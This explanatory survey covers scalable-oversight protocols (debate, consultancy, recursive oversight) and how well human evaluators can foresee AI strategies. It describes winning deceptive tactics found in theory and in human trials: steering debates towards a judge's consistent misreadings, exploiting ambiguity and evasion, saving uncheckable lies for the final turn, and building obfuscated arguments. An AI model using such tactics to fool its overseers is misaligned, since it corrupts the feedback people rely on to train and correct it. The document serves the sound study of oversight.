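# How well human evaluators can anticipate the strategic responses of capable AI systems in oversight protocols

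## What evaluators have to predict in an oversight protocol

An oversight protocol is a set of rules by which people supervise an AI system whose work they cannot fully check. The rules determine who answers a question, who may criticise the answer, how much of the material a human sees, and how the human's verdict becomes a reward used to train the system. Researchers call the study of such protocols scalable oversight. The proposed protocols all aim to replace a judgment that people would get wrong with judgments they can get right.

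Developers need oversight protocols because of how they train AI systems. People mark the outputs they prefer, and training pushes the system towards whatever earned approval. This works as long as people can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks at increasing levels of difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They can't perform others but can still judge the result. For example, they can see whether a robot with an unfamiliar body did a backflip, even if they couldn't show it how. On harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, and a criticism of the answer may have flaws of its own.

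*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether or how it will run. Their approval is then no longer evidence that the program is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds this problem throughout alignment research. When judges cannot assess correctness, more feedback of the same kind mostly teaches the system what people approve of.

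### Debate, consultancy and recursive oversight

Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue opposing sides and a judge decides who is right. Both systems see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner, perhaps under the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One side's win is the other's loss. The debaters learn by self-play: copies of a system play each other many times over, as the program AlphaZero did to master Go. The debates matter mostly in training, since a system that has learned to open with answers it can defend may afterwards just give the answer. Irving and colleagues rest the scheme on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat its truth in any particular setting as an empirical matter. (They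 also draw an analogy with complexity theory, in which perfect debaters let a limited judge settle very hard questions.)

In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a comparison condition, to find out how much the second debater contributes. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, for instance, compares it with full debate, debate limited to opening statements, and direct question answering. Without an opponent to point out omissions, the judge has to foresee that the consultant may leave out an inconvenient fact, and ask about it.

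Recursive oversight splits a hard judgment into easier ones, or uses overseen systems to help oversee stronger ones. *The Oversight Game* (2025) lists iterated amplification and debate among the proposed ways of supervising systems that may outperform people. In iterated amplification, humans break a hard question into smaller ones, and a model learns to give answers consistent with the breakdown. Recursive reward modelling is a variant in which AI assistants help people evaluate the next system's work. A person who could not check a 300-page safety report might, with help, check each of several hundred short steps. But people then have to get the small judgments right, and those judgments have to combine into a correct overall judgment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* questions whether they will in either debate or recursive reward modelling, because neither has a good way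 to combine correlated evidence. For example, forty approvals that all rely on the same mistaken assumption provide little more evidence than one.

### Strategic responses

In each of these protocols, a strategic response is behaviour that the AI system adopts because of how the protocol or its judge rewards it. This includes good behaviour, such as a debater looking for the shortest decisive refutation, as well as bad behaviour, such as a debater overwhelming the judge with jargon. A strategic response does not require an intention to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, observe that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from what people call best and still exploit their biases in complicated ways.

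Evaluators can foresee a one-step response fairly easily. If judges like confident answers, the system will sound confident. Responses that run over several steps are harder to foresee, as Irving and colleagues' example of a debate shows. Someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and Bali looks right again. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would have chosen Bali without thinking about passports, and one who stopped a statement later would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. The debate therefore ends when one debater resigns, no longer believing that another statement would change the judge's mind, rather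 than when the judge feels sure.

The debaters do most of the looking ahead here. Bob's opening is good only if he can answer the passport problem, and Alice's objection is worth making only if he can't. Alice also can't change her answer, because a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through has admitted that the first answer was beaten, and should lose. Irving and Askell describe another line the debate could have taken. Alaska's advocate objects that Bali is too hot, and the opponent replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The advocate then says that Alaska is pleasant in summer, but the opponent points out that it is January, so Alaska loses on this line too. If Alaska's advocate is good at predicting which lines win, a single lost debate is evidence about all the lines the advocate chose not to try, and the judge never has to see them. If the debaters predict badly,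 they miss important arguments and the answers get worse.

Now suppose that the expedited service does not exist, the judge cannot look it up, and Bob's reply is the last permitted statement, so his lie wins. Under a length limit, nobody can answer the last speaker's claims, and a debater trained to win may learn to save its uncheckable claims for that moment. A designer would have needed to foresee this fairly abstract problem. Alice could rebut the lie if she had one more turn and a fact the judge could verify. Both papers insist on such facts, noting that debating the result of a coin flip is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

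### Designer, judge and certifier

In this field, "evaluator" can mean any person who oversees an AI system, even though different oversight jobs require different kinds of foresight.

The designer writes the rules before training and has to predict which strategies training will produce. An average strategy is a poor guide. Irving and Askell warn that experimenters who pick debaters at random might conclude that honesty wins, when more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. Experimenters can let debaters practise and keep the ones who win most, but a better strategy may still exist that nobody has found.

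Informal trials of debate between people show how a small detail of the set-up can decide the outcome. In one game, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge at the end. The honest player usually won by narrowing the dispute to smaller and smaller regions of the image. But a judge could also expose the liar by giving each side fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to lie fluently at speed. An AI debater might have no such difficulty, so a human trial can make a protocol look safer than it is. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who chose the liar as the winner. The judge had misunderstood the question, but the honest debater didn't know this and never corrected a mistake that would have been easy to fix. For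 the next debate, the experimenters let a judge ask questions throughout.

The judge encounters a strategy while the protocol is running. The judge's task is easier than the designer's because the strategy is already in the text the judge reads, and an opponent may point it out, but it is also harder because the judge has to decide the particular case with limited time and knowledge.

The certifier comes last and has to vouch that nobody missed a harmful strategy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a demanding version of this job. In a future where AI systems do much of the safety research, someone must combine many research outputs into an overall safety assessment. Nobody can measure alignment directly, so the outputs report on proxies, such as honesty evaluations or probes of a model's internal workings, and mistakes about what a proxy implies can go unnoticed. An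 over-optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone caught the mistake. Researchers ordinarily learn by trial and error, but here the first error might be catastrophic. The certifier's claim also concerns strategies that no one has observed, so it is closer to the designer's forecast than to the judge's verdict.

### Predicting, recognising, and judging correctly without either

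A judge overseeing a strategic AI system might predict its strategy in advance, recognise the strategy when the system plays it, or reach the right verdict without doing either. People who write about whether humans can "keep up with" such systems often conflate these abilities. Debate depends heavily on the third, which Irving and colleagues illustrate with Go. An amateur watching two professionals cannot predict their moves or understand them, but can still count the score at the end to tell who won, and so who is probably the better player.

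Someone can also have one of these abilities without another. A designer may predict that debaters will exploit ambiguous words, but then read a transcript and miss the ambiguous word that makes an argument misleading. A judge may spot a fallacy that no designer had imagined. A test of one ability is therefore weak evidence about the others unless someone shows that they are linked.

Recognition is perhaps the easiest of them to measure. *Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, borrows its method from signal detection theory, the psychology of telling signals from noise. The judge sorts a debater's subclaims into truthful and manipulative ones. Counting a flagged manipulative subclaim as a hit and a flagged truthful one as a false alarm, the standard score is

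d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A judge who flags 84% of the manipulative subclaims and 16% of the truthful ones scores about 2; a judge who flags both kinds equally often scores 0. A companion measure, meta-d′, captures how well the judge's confidence tracks those successes and failures, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ shows whether judges know when they are being fooled. The proposal treats a ratio below about 0.4 as a possible sign of overconfidence or of susceptibility to manipulation. None of this would reveal whether the same judge could have named the manipulation beforehand.

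If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the judge in a debate does not have to predict or recognize deceptive strategies, because the opponent points them out and the judge only has to follow the argument. But whether this holds for a given judge depends on that judge's weaknesses and on whether debaters will learn to exploit them during training. Debate therefore shifts much of the work of prediction from the judge to the protocol's designer and certifier. They can reduce that work by training debaters and observing what they do, though this only reveals the strategies that the training happens to reach.

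### Limits on the human side

Irving and Askell argued early on for studying these human weaknesses directly. They called on social scientists to run debates with people in every role, so that the research could begin before AI systems were able to argue in ordinary language. They suspected that a judge above some threshold of ability would reach better answers with debate than alone, while below it debaters would learn to play to the judge's biases. This was an intuition, and they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on. One source of hope was the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and improved with practice, which suggested that there might be "superjudges" too. The analogy is looser for protocol designers, though, because a system in training can adapt to the judge's blind spots, while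 world events don't usually adapt to the forecaster's.

Systematic errors, which recur in the same kind of case, matter most here because they don't average out over many judgments as random errors do, and a system trained on the verdicts can learn to exploit them. Adding judges does not always help. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, by which majority voting turns judgments slightly better than chance into strong ones, but judgments slightly worse than chance into very bad ones. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue that systematic errors threaten oversight protocols in particular, and they reanalyse earlier work that had seemed to show a benefit from a simple protocol.

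Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) that human judgments enter at every stage of alignment, from choosing the training data to auditing the finished system, and that their cognitive and social properties "remain strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks: people's judgments are biased and shift with context; their values differ and are open to dispute; they can attend to only so much output at a time; their counterfactual reasoning is limited; and they can verify only what their expertise covers.

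*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists familiar biases and shortcuts in human judgement. Irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences, numerical estimates drift towards an anchor, and people "satisfice", ending a search at the first acceptable option. An evaluator who satisfices while looking for loopholes will stop at the first plausible set of loopholes. AISI notes that an auditor will struggle to stay alert for a rare bad action when nearly all the AI actions they watch are harmless.

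Limited counterfactual reasoning is the weakness most relevant to the designer's problem. Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would happen if something were different. A designer might ask what a debater would do if the rules allowed one more turn, and a certifier might ask whether a system that behaved well under test would behave the same with a different judge. Expertise does not obviously remove the difficulty, because an expert who can check an answer can still be poor at imagining the wrong answers that a capable opponent would make persuasive.

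Several kinds of evidence bear on how well people make these predictions. Mathematical work examines what debate requires of its judge, and games from behavioural economics measure how many steps ahead people reason about one another. In other experiments, people predict how AI players and models will act. Researchers have also staged debates between people, had human judges assess AI debaters, and used weaker AI models as stand-ins for the human judge. Most of the debate experiments measure verdicts. Few studies of any kind have people record a forecast of the strategy an AI system will adopt under a given set of rules, and then compare it with what the system does. Research agendas have a similar gap. Irving and Askell's seven questions for social scientists cover how good judges are, how to select and train them, whether their skill carries over between fields, how to combine them, and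 which questions and debate formats suit them. None concerns how well people foresee a debater's strategy. Evidence on prediction therefore has to come largely from games against other people and from cases where a protocol's designers were surprised.

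## Theory: how much foresight debate asks of the judge

Debate is a two-player zero-sum game, because one debater's win is the other's loss. Theoretical work on debate mostly studies Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither debater could gain by switching alone. A zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but a given debater's expected payoff is the same in all of them, so it makes sense to ask who wins when both sides play as well as possible.

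Irving and colleagues claim that in this kind of play, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If Bob can refute any lie Alice tells, and the judge finds the refutation more convincing than the lie, then Alice does best to tell the truth. They also hope that self-play will get close to an equilibrium, and that the resulting debaters will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. The rules of the game don't guarantee any of this.

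### Letting the opponent look ahead

Irving and colleagues support their claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Doubling the input might multiply the work by four or eight, for example. They prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

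The argument builds up from very short debates. A judge alone can settle any question q that some check H(q) answers. If Alice may offer evidence x, the judge can settle whether any x passes the check, written ∃x H(q, x), even if the judge could never have found x. If Bob may then reply with y, the judge can settle whether some x survives every possible reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all", and debates with a polynomial number of statements cover all of PSPACE.

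A judge evaluating such a formula alone would need to think through every x, every reply to it, and every reply to that reply. In a debate, Alice chooses x after considering the replies, Bob chooses the most damaging reply, and the judge applies H once, to the statements they made.

However, the theorem lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas designers who work with people can adjust human judgement only through instructions, training and selection.

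### A debate about 1,024 numbers

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many primes there are below a very large number. Alice states a count for the whole range and for half of it, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they keep halving until only one number is left for the judge to test. The same method works for an ordinary sum.

Suppose Alice and Bob dispute the total of a table of 1,024 numbers. The true total is 51,200, but Alice claims 51,206. She has to give a subtotal for each half of the table, and the judge checks that the two add up to her claim. If the halves really sum to 25,000 and 26,200, she could say 25,000 and 26,206, or 25,003 and 26,203, but at least one subtotal must be false. Bob names a false one. Alice then splits that half into two quarters, and again at least one of her figures must be false. After ten splits, one entry remains.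 Alice says it is a 7, the judge looks it up and sees a 1, and Bob wins. If Alice had told the truth from the start, every subtotal would have been right, and Bob would have lost whichever half he challenged.

The judge did ten additions and looked up one number. They didn't have to guess where Alice would hide the error or notice how she was hiding it. Bob needed to know the true subtotals. The designer needed to see in advance that a false total can't have two true halves. That is easy to see for sums, but the equivalent may be much less obvious for an argument about economic policy.

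### Average-case and worst-case error

Now suppose the judge always misreads the same ten entries, about 1% of the table. Each contains a 1 that the judge sees as a 7, perhaps because of a printing fault. The judge's average-case error, measured by testing it on randomly chosen entries, will be about 1%. Its worst-case error is the error rate on the entry it reads least reliably, and here that is 100%.

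Alice knows about the misread entries, including entry 613. At each split, she gives the true subtotal for the part without entry 613 and adds 6 to the subtotal for the part that contains it. Bob correctly pursues the false subtotal and reaches entry 613 after ten splits. Alice says it is a 7 and the judge also sees a 7, so Alice wins, and she can use this strategy every time.

Bob can win only by challenging a true subtotal and steering play towards a different misread entry, where Alice has correctly claimed a 1 but the judge sees a 7 and rules for Bob. The same strategy would beat Alice even if all her claims were true. If both debaters know all ten errors, the only total that Alice can defend against every challenge is 51,260. Optimal debate therefore still gives a definite answer, but it is the sum of the entries as the judge reads them, not the true sum.

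Random misreadings would do far less harm. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of misreading whichever entry came up in each debate, Alice couldn't steer the debate toward a mistake, and her lie would work about once in a hundred debates. A judge's average error rate is a good guide to its reliability when nobody chooses the cases, but not in debate, where the debaters choose them.

Irving and colleagues found some of this steering in a small experiment with AI debaters. The judge was an image classifier that identified handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, with 59.4% accuracy. Two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each. They chose their pixels by searching through thousands of possible continuations and testing them on the judge itself. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. (When the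 liar didn't have to commit to one digit at the start, this fell to 74.4%.)

Searching for persuasive pixels therefore helped the honest debater a good deal on average. But the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, while the judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because their rules let debaters reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

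### What the debaters have to compute

The PSPACE theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. This is a serious gap, since an honest debater may have a winning reply that no real system could find in time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that limit how much computation the honest debater needs. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs only on the order of T log T steps to win, however much computation the liar uses. In the basic version, the judge also consults human judgement a fixed number of times, regardless of T. The conference version (2024) compares this with the 2018 proposal, where the number of human judgements could grow polynomially with T.

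Their simplest protocol uses cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step against the earlier entries it depends on. In the dispute about 1,024 numbers, Alice would write down all her running totals at once and Bob would point to the first bad addition.

A second version allows for people who disagree with one another. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and an AI system reviewing the literature has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob challenges her, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters.

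This works only if small errors in such estimates can't change the final answer much. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K, a constant that measures how much those errors can change the answer. An average of many yes-or-no answers is robust to small errors, but a single mistaken answer changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even.

The guarantee depends on two further assumptions. The first is that a written chain of reasoning exists that people could in principle have checked in full, given enough time. The second is that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, since Alice has to know what the raters would say without asking them. This second assumption is a little worrying for safety, because a system that can predict people's judgements this well can presumably predict their mistakes too.

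Without these limits on the problem, a dishonest debater may need little computation to produce an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to reduce this difficulty. A second debater may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops doubly-efficient protocols with a single AI system for computations that consult an outside source of judgement.

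### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the minimum number of bits that a judge must read, from the question or the transcript, to reach the right verdict.

Their main upper bound applies to problems that a network of s logic gates can solve, where each gate combines two bits into one. The judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts her work or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, then its two inputs and the output Alice claimed, which take one bit each. For a network of a million gates, the total is about 23 bits. A second bound suits networks with few layers. The debaters trace a path from the final output back to a single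 input, and the judge reads one bit per layer plus that input.

The judge can't do much better than this, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n of them. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach at most about 2^ℓ different bits across all possible questions. If that is fewer than n, the judge would never read some bit that matters. Letting the judge choose bits at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits, even if one verdict in three may be wrong.

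Together, the results show that a judge who reads some fixed multiple of log n bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that may depend on the size of the question but not on its content. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, regardless of its complexity. That figure is the lower bound, log₂ of a million, and it leaves out the multiple. If checking the debate took a network of a trillion gates, the upper bound would be about 43. Both numbers are tiny compared with the amount of work Alice has to write down.

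These bounds again assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who reads every bit correctly. The judge reads so few bits that each one matters a great deal. If the judge predictably misread the output of a certain gate, Alice could put her one false step there, and nothing else the judge reads would reveal it.

### When truth-telling wins

In the protocols above, Alice has to make claims about large parts of the problem, such as subtotals. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simpler game where debaters can only reveal individual facts. They measure a debate by the error in the answer that wins under optimal play, either in the least favourable state of the world or on average over all states.

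In this "feature debate", the world is a long list of numbers called features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each debater reveals one feature per round. The judge is nearly ideal, since it starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on every feature, but it has two weaknesses. It can follow only N rounds, and it has no foresight about strategy, because it treats the features as if they had turned up by chance when a debater selected them.

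If the answer depends on no more than N features, debate is guaranteed to reach the true answer, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. With just one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as possible, and for some questions it averages half the maximum.

Kovařík and Carey construct questions on which debate goes wrong in recognisable ways. In one, the answer is yes only if all K features equal 1. When the true answer is yes, the honest debater has to reveal all K, while the liar only has to avoid helping. In another, the answer depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and the judge expects 1s to be rare. Each 1 revealed then flips the judge from one confident opinion to the opposite one, right up to the end. A liar can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that the honest debater must use a turn to explain away. If each explanation takes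 several turns, the judge may run out of patience before the debate returns to the original question.

A designer can avoid these failures by allowing enough rounds, but must know beforehand how many facts matter. For the table of 1,024 numbers, the guarantee for feature debate would require 1,024 rounds. The halving debate needs only ten splits because Alice has to commit to subtotals. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are probably critical to debate's success, although their model leaves them out.

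The truth does better when each fact is an independent piece of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each fact then shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount. Each debater presents their strongest evidence first, and it no longer matters who speaks last. Any remaining error comes from evidence the debaters had no time to present, and it is small if that evidence roughly balances between the two sides. The judge can stop early once the losing side's remaining arguments are too weak to change the result. Kovařík and Carey also find that short debates give approximately correct answers when a few features account for most of the answer and the rest matter less and less.

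### Imperfect debaters and biased judges

Real debaters won't play perfectly. In the dispute about 1,024 numbers, suppose that the judge reads every entry correctly but Bob challenges the wrong half 5% of the time. Alice puts her whole error in one half at each split, so after a single mistake by Bob, all her remaining figures can be true. The probability that Bob gets through ten splits without a mistake is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so Alice's lie succeeds about 40% of the time. To reduce this to 1%, Bob would have to choose correctly 99.9% of the time. The judge can therefore do without planning only if the opposing debater is extremely reliable, and longer arguments require even greater reliability.

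Self-play prevents a strong liar from facing a weak opponent, but Irving and colleagues leave open whether nearly optimal debaters are nearly honest. They also worry that training could cycle. Both debaters might become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and a debater that starts lying again could then win.

Kovařík and Carey expect that stronger debaters will sometimes win while arguing for the wrong answer. They also expect losing debaters to complicate matters in the hope of a lucky verdict, as losing Go players do. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges could give graded scores instead of a simple win or loss, so that debaters lose points by taking gambles that usually backfire.

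A biased judge causes a different problem. The PSPACE theorem still holds in a sense, because its proof works for any check H. Optimal debate still evaluates the formula exactly, but it uses the check the judge actually applies instead of the one the designer intended, which is why two perfect debaters end up at 51,260.

Doubly-efficient debate can handle a judge whose answers vary at random, as long as the computation is robust to small errors. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict then makes a wrong result unlikely. Repetition doesn't help if the judge is consistently wrong about particular queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open in 2023 whether debate could work if the judge errs on a limited but arbitrary set of queries, or on a randomly selected set. Random selection wouldn't be enough to protect the table of numbers, because Alice would need only one entry that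 the judge consistently misread, as long as she knew where it was.

People's biases are harder to model than misread digits. Kovařík and Carey suggest starting with a judge who has the wrong prior probabilities, and warn that the failures they found in worst-case worlds might then become normal. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Debaters would probably learn both to reduce this bias and to amplify it. Whether that helps the truth depends on which is easier, and the theory doesn't settle this.

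Designers can detect some failures by measurement. In feature debate, the largest error is at least half the difference between the judge's final beliefs under the two speaking orders. Kovařík and Carey therefore recommend swapping the order and treating a large change in the judge's final belief as a warning. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, since an opinion that still swings at the end means the debate hasn't converged.

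Neither test would expose the ten entries the judge misreads. The debater defending 51,260 wins no matter which debater has to state the subtotals, and the judge feels as sure of the last reading as of any other. The designer would have to find the misread entries by comparing the judge's readings with a correct copy of the table. Random checks would find the first one after about a hundred entries, but finding all ten would take more than 900 checks on average.

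## Early human trials: dishonest strategies the designers had not foreseen

The theory behind debate assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument and direct the judge to it. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested this with people in every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the team staged debates, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, and changed the rules when they found one. Christiano and Irving, who had proposed debate the year before, both worked on the trials, so the failures were ones that debate's own designers had missed or underestimated.

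### Expert debaters and lay judges

In the trials, two debaters who understood a question argued in front of a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their judges. Barnes and colleagues compare the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. They thought that if no set of rules could get helpful answers out of human experts, it would probably also be hard to train AI systems with superhuman expertise to give them.

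The researchers began with a fairly conventional experiment. Debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers. The team would then compare the workers' verdicts with the guesses they made before reading anything, and with the answers they gave after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

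After this, Barnes and colleagues stopped looking for a small statistical advantage. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and they wanted participants to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. They also gave up on large samples and mostly debated among themselves, so that they could repair the rules quickly. They don't report how often judges were right, so it's hard to tell how close any version of the rules came to the 90% target.

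Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky physics problems that need little mathematics. For example, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? (It stays the same.) Good questions were hard to find. One about slinkies failed because videos settled the answer but the team couldn't easily explain it. Several others looked fine until someone had to write the dishonest argument and noticed a reasonable case for a different answer.

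### Evasion and ambiguity

The first problem was that dishonest debaters in free-text debates could evade a question by ignoring it, pretending to misunderstand it, or complaining that it was too vague to answer. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The opponent stalled by asking what "the density varying" meant, and then asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. Dishonest debaters also did well by framing the discussion so that the problem was broken down in the wrong way, and then making claims that were individually true but pointed to the wrong answer.

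In the halving debate about 1,024 numbers, Alice can't do any of this, because the rules make her split whichever subtotal Bob names. The team tried to give ordinary arguments a similar structure. In each round, both debaters wrote an argument at the same time, using two to four claims and at most 250 characters, and then objected to parts of the other's argument. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the final round won the whole debate, so the judge only had to decide one narrow point.

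These rules made a second problem, ambiguity, much more visible. In one debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means just the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there isn't one. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the claim being challenged. The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge, but this didn't work reliably in so few characters. Judges couldn't simply penalise ambiguity either, because the honest debater also had to write in short, ambiguous phrases.

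The team responded by adding cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, a copy of that debater is saved, and the opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since been attacked, so it can't tailor its answer. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" covers the air or only the ice. If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "both", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

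In the complexity-theory version of debate, cross-examination extends the problems a judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is believed to be a larger class, and the proof of an answer in it may be exponentially long. This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

The evidence from people is more limited. A human debater can't be copied, so the team had to approximate saved copies. In one version, a debater who got a surprising answer could return to the earlier round and replay the debate from there, which relied on both sides acting in good faith. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate would answer the question, but the team hadn't yet tested this version in 2019. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", based on several worked examples. They thought a mixture of evasion and inconsistency might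 still defeat it. They also worried about how AI debaters would train under this rule, since each would benefit from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own saved copies, and the opponent might be a copy of the same model.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes further trials in 2020 and a longer list of repairs. Some of the new problems came from earlier repairs. Once each round had to continue with a single claim, a dishonest debater could make several true claims that were misleading only in combination, leaving the honest debater no false claim to pick. The team added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported overall, and the honest debater could pick that question instead. When the rules chose at random who would select the next topic, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question so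 that the debate never reached anything the judge could decide. The team therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the topic.

Dishonest debaters could also gain by exaggerating probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the more accurate forecast wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced this rule with a score based on how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other. With a logarithmic score, the honest debater loses about 0.02 points when the claim is true and gains about 5.3 when it is false, so honesty scores better on average.

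The designers had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a false conclusion whose flawed step neither the judge nor the opposing debater can locate. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, exactly one of which is false. Her opponent, Bob, knows the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because he has a different and simpler argument against it, but all 100 steps look equally plausible to him. If he challenges one at random, he has a 1% chance of picking the false step. Otherwise, the judge examines a true step and Alice wins. To have a 90% chance of catching her, Bob would need to challenge 90 steps, which would save the judge little work compared with reading the whole argument.

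The judge can't fix this by siding with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a valid argument with 100 steps. The judge would see almost the same thing in both cases: a long argument, an opponent who can't name a flaw, and a step that turns out to be true when somebody checks it.

The team had encountered an example in 2019, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. She was confident that, without friction, both would squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. She was pretty sure this was wrong, but as the honest debater she couldn't find the error. The judge might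 still have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but only by weighing two large arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false because A can't imply F. Neither debater knows which one it is. Alice then defends each claim in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, as many as there were entries in the table of numbers. In that debate Bob could tell which half was false at every split. Here he has to guess all ten times, so he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false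 claim.

As far as the researchers could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments were often long too. Two that they wrote out had around 30 claims each when less than half complete, and judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to favour the honest side. The researchers concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random challenges to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn it.

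It is less certain how hard the flaws were to find. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find them, the reply was "Not systematically".

### What the designers had foreseen

The designers had predicted that a failure like obfuscated arguments could exist, but they hadn't predicted a practical strategy for producing it. Barnes and Christiano note that Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier, since optimal play in a debate can require more computation than any real debater has. The new findings were how often human debaters could create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language, and how closely the result resembled honest play.

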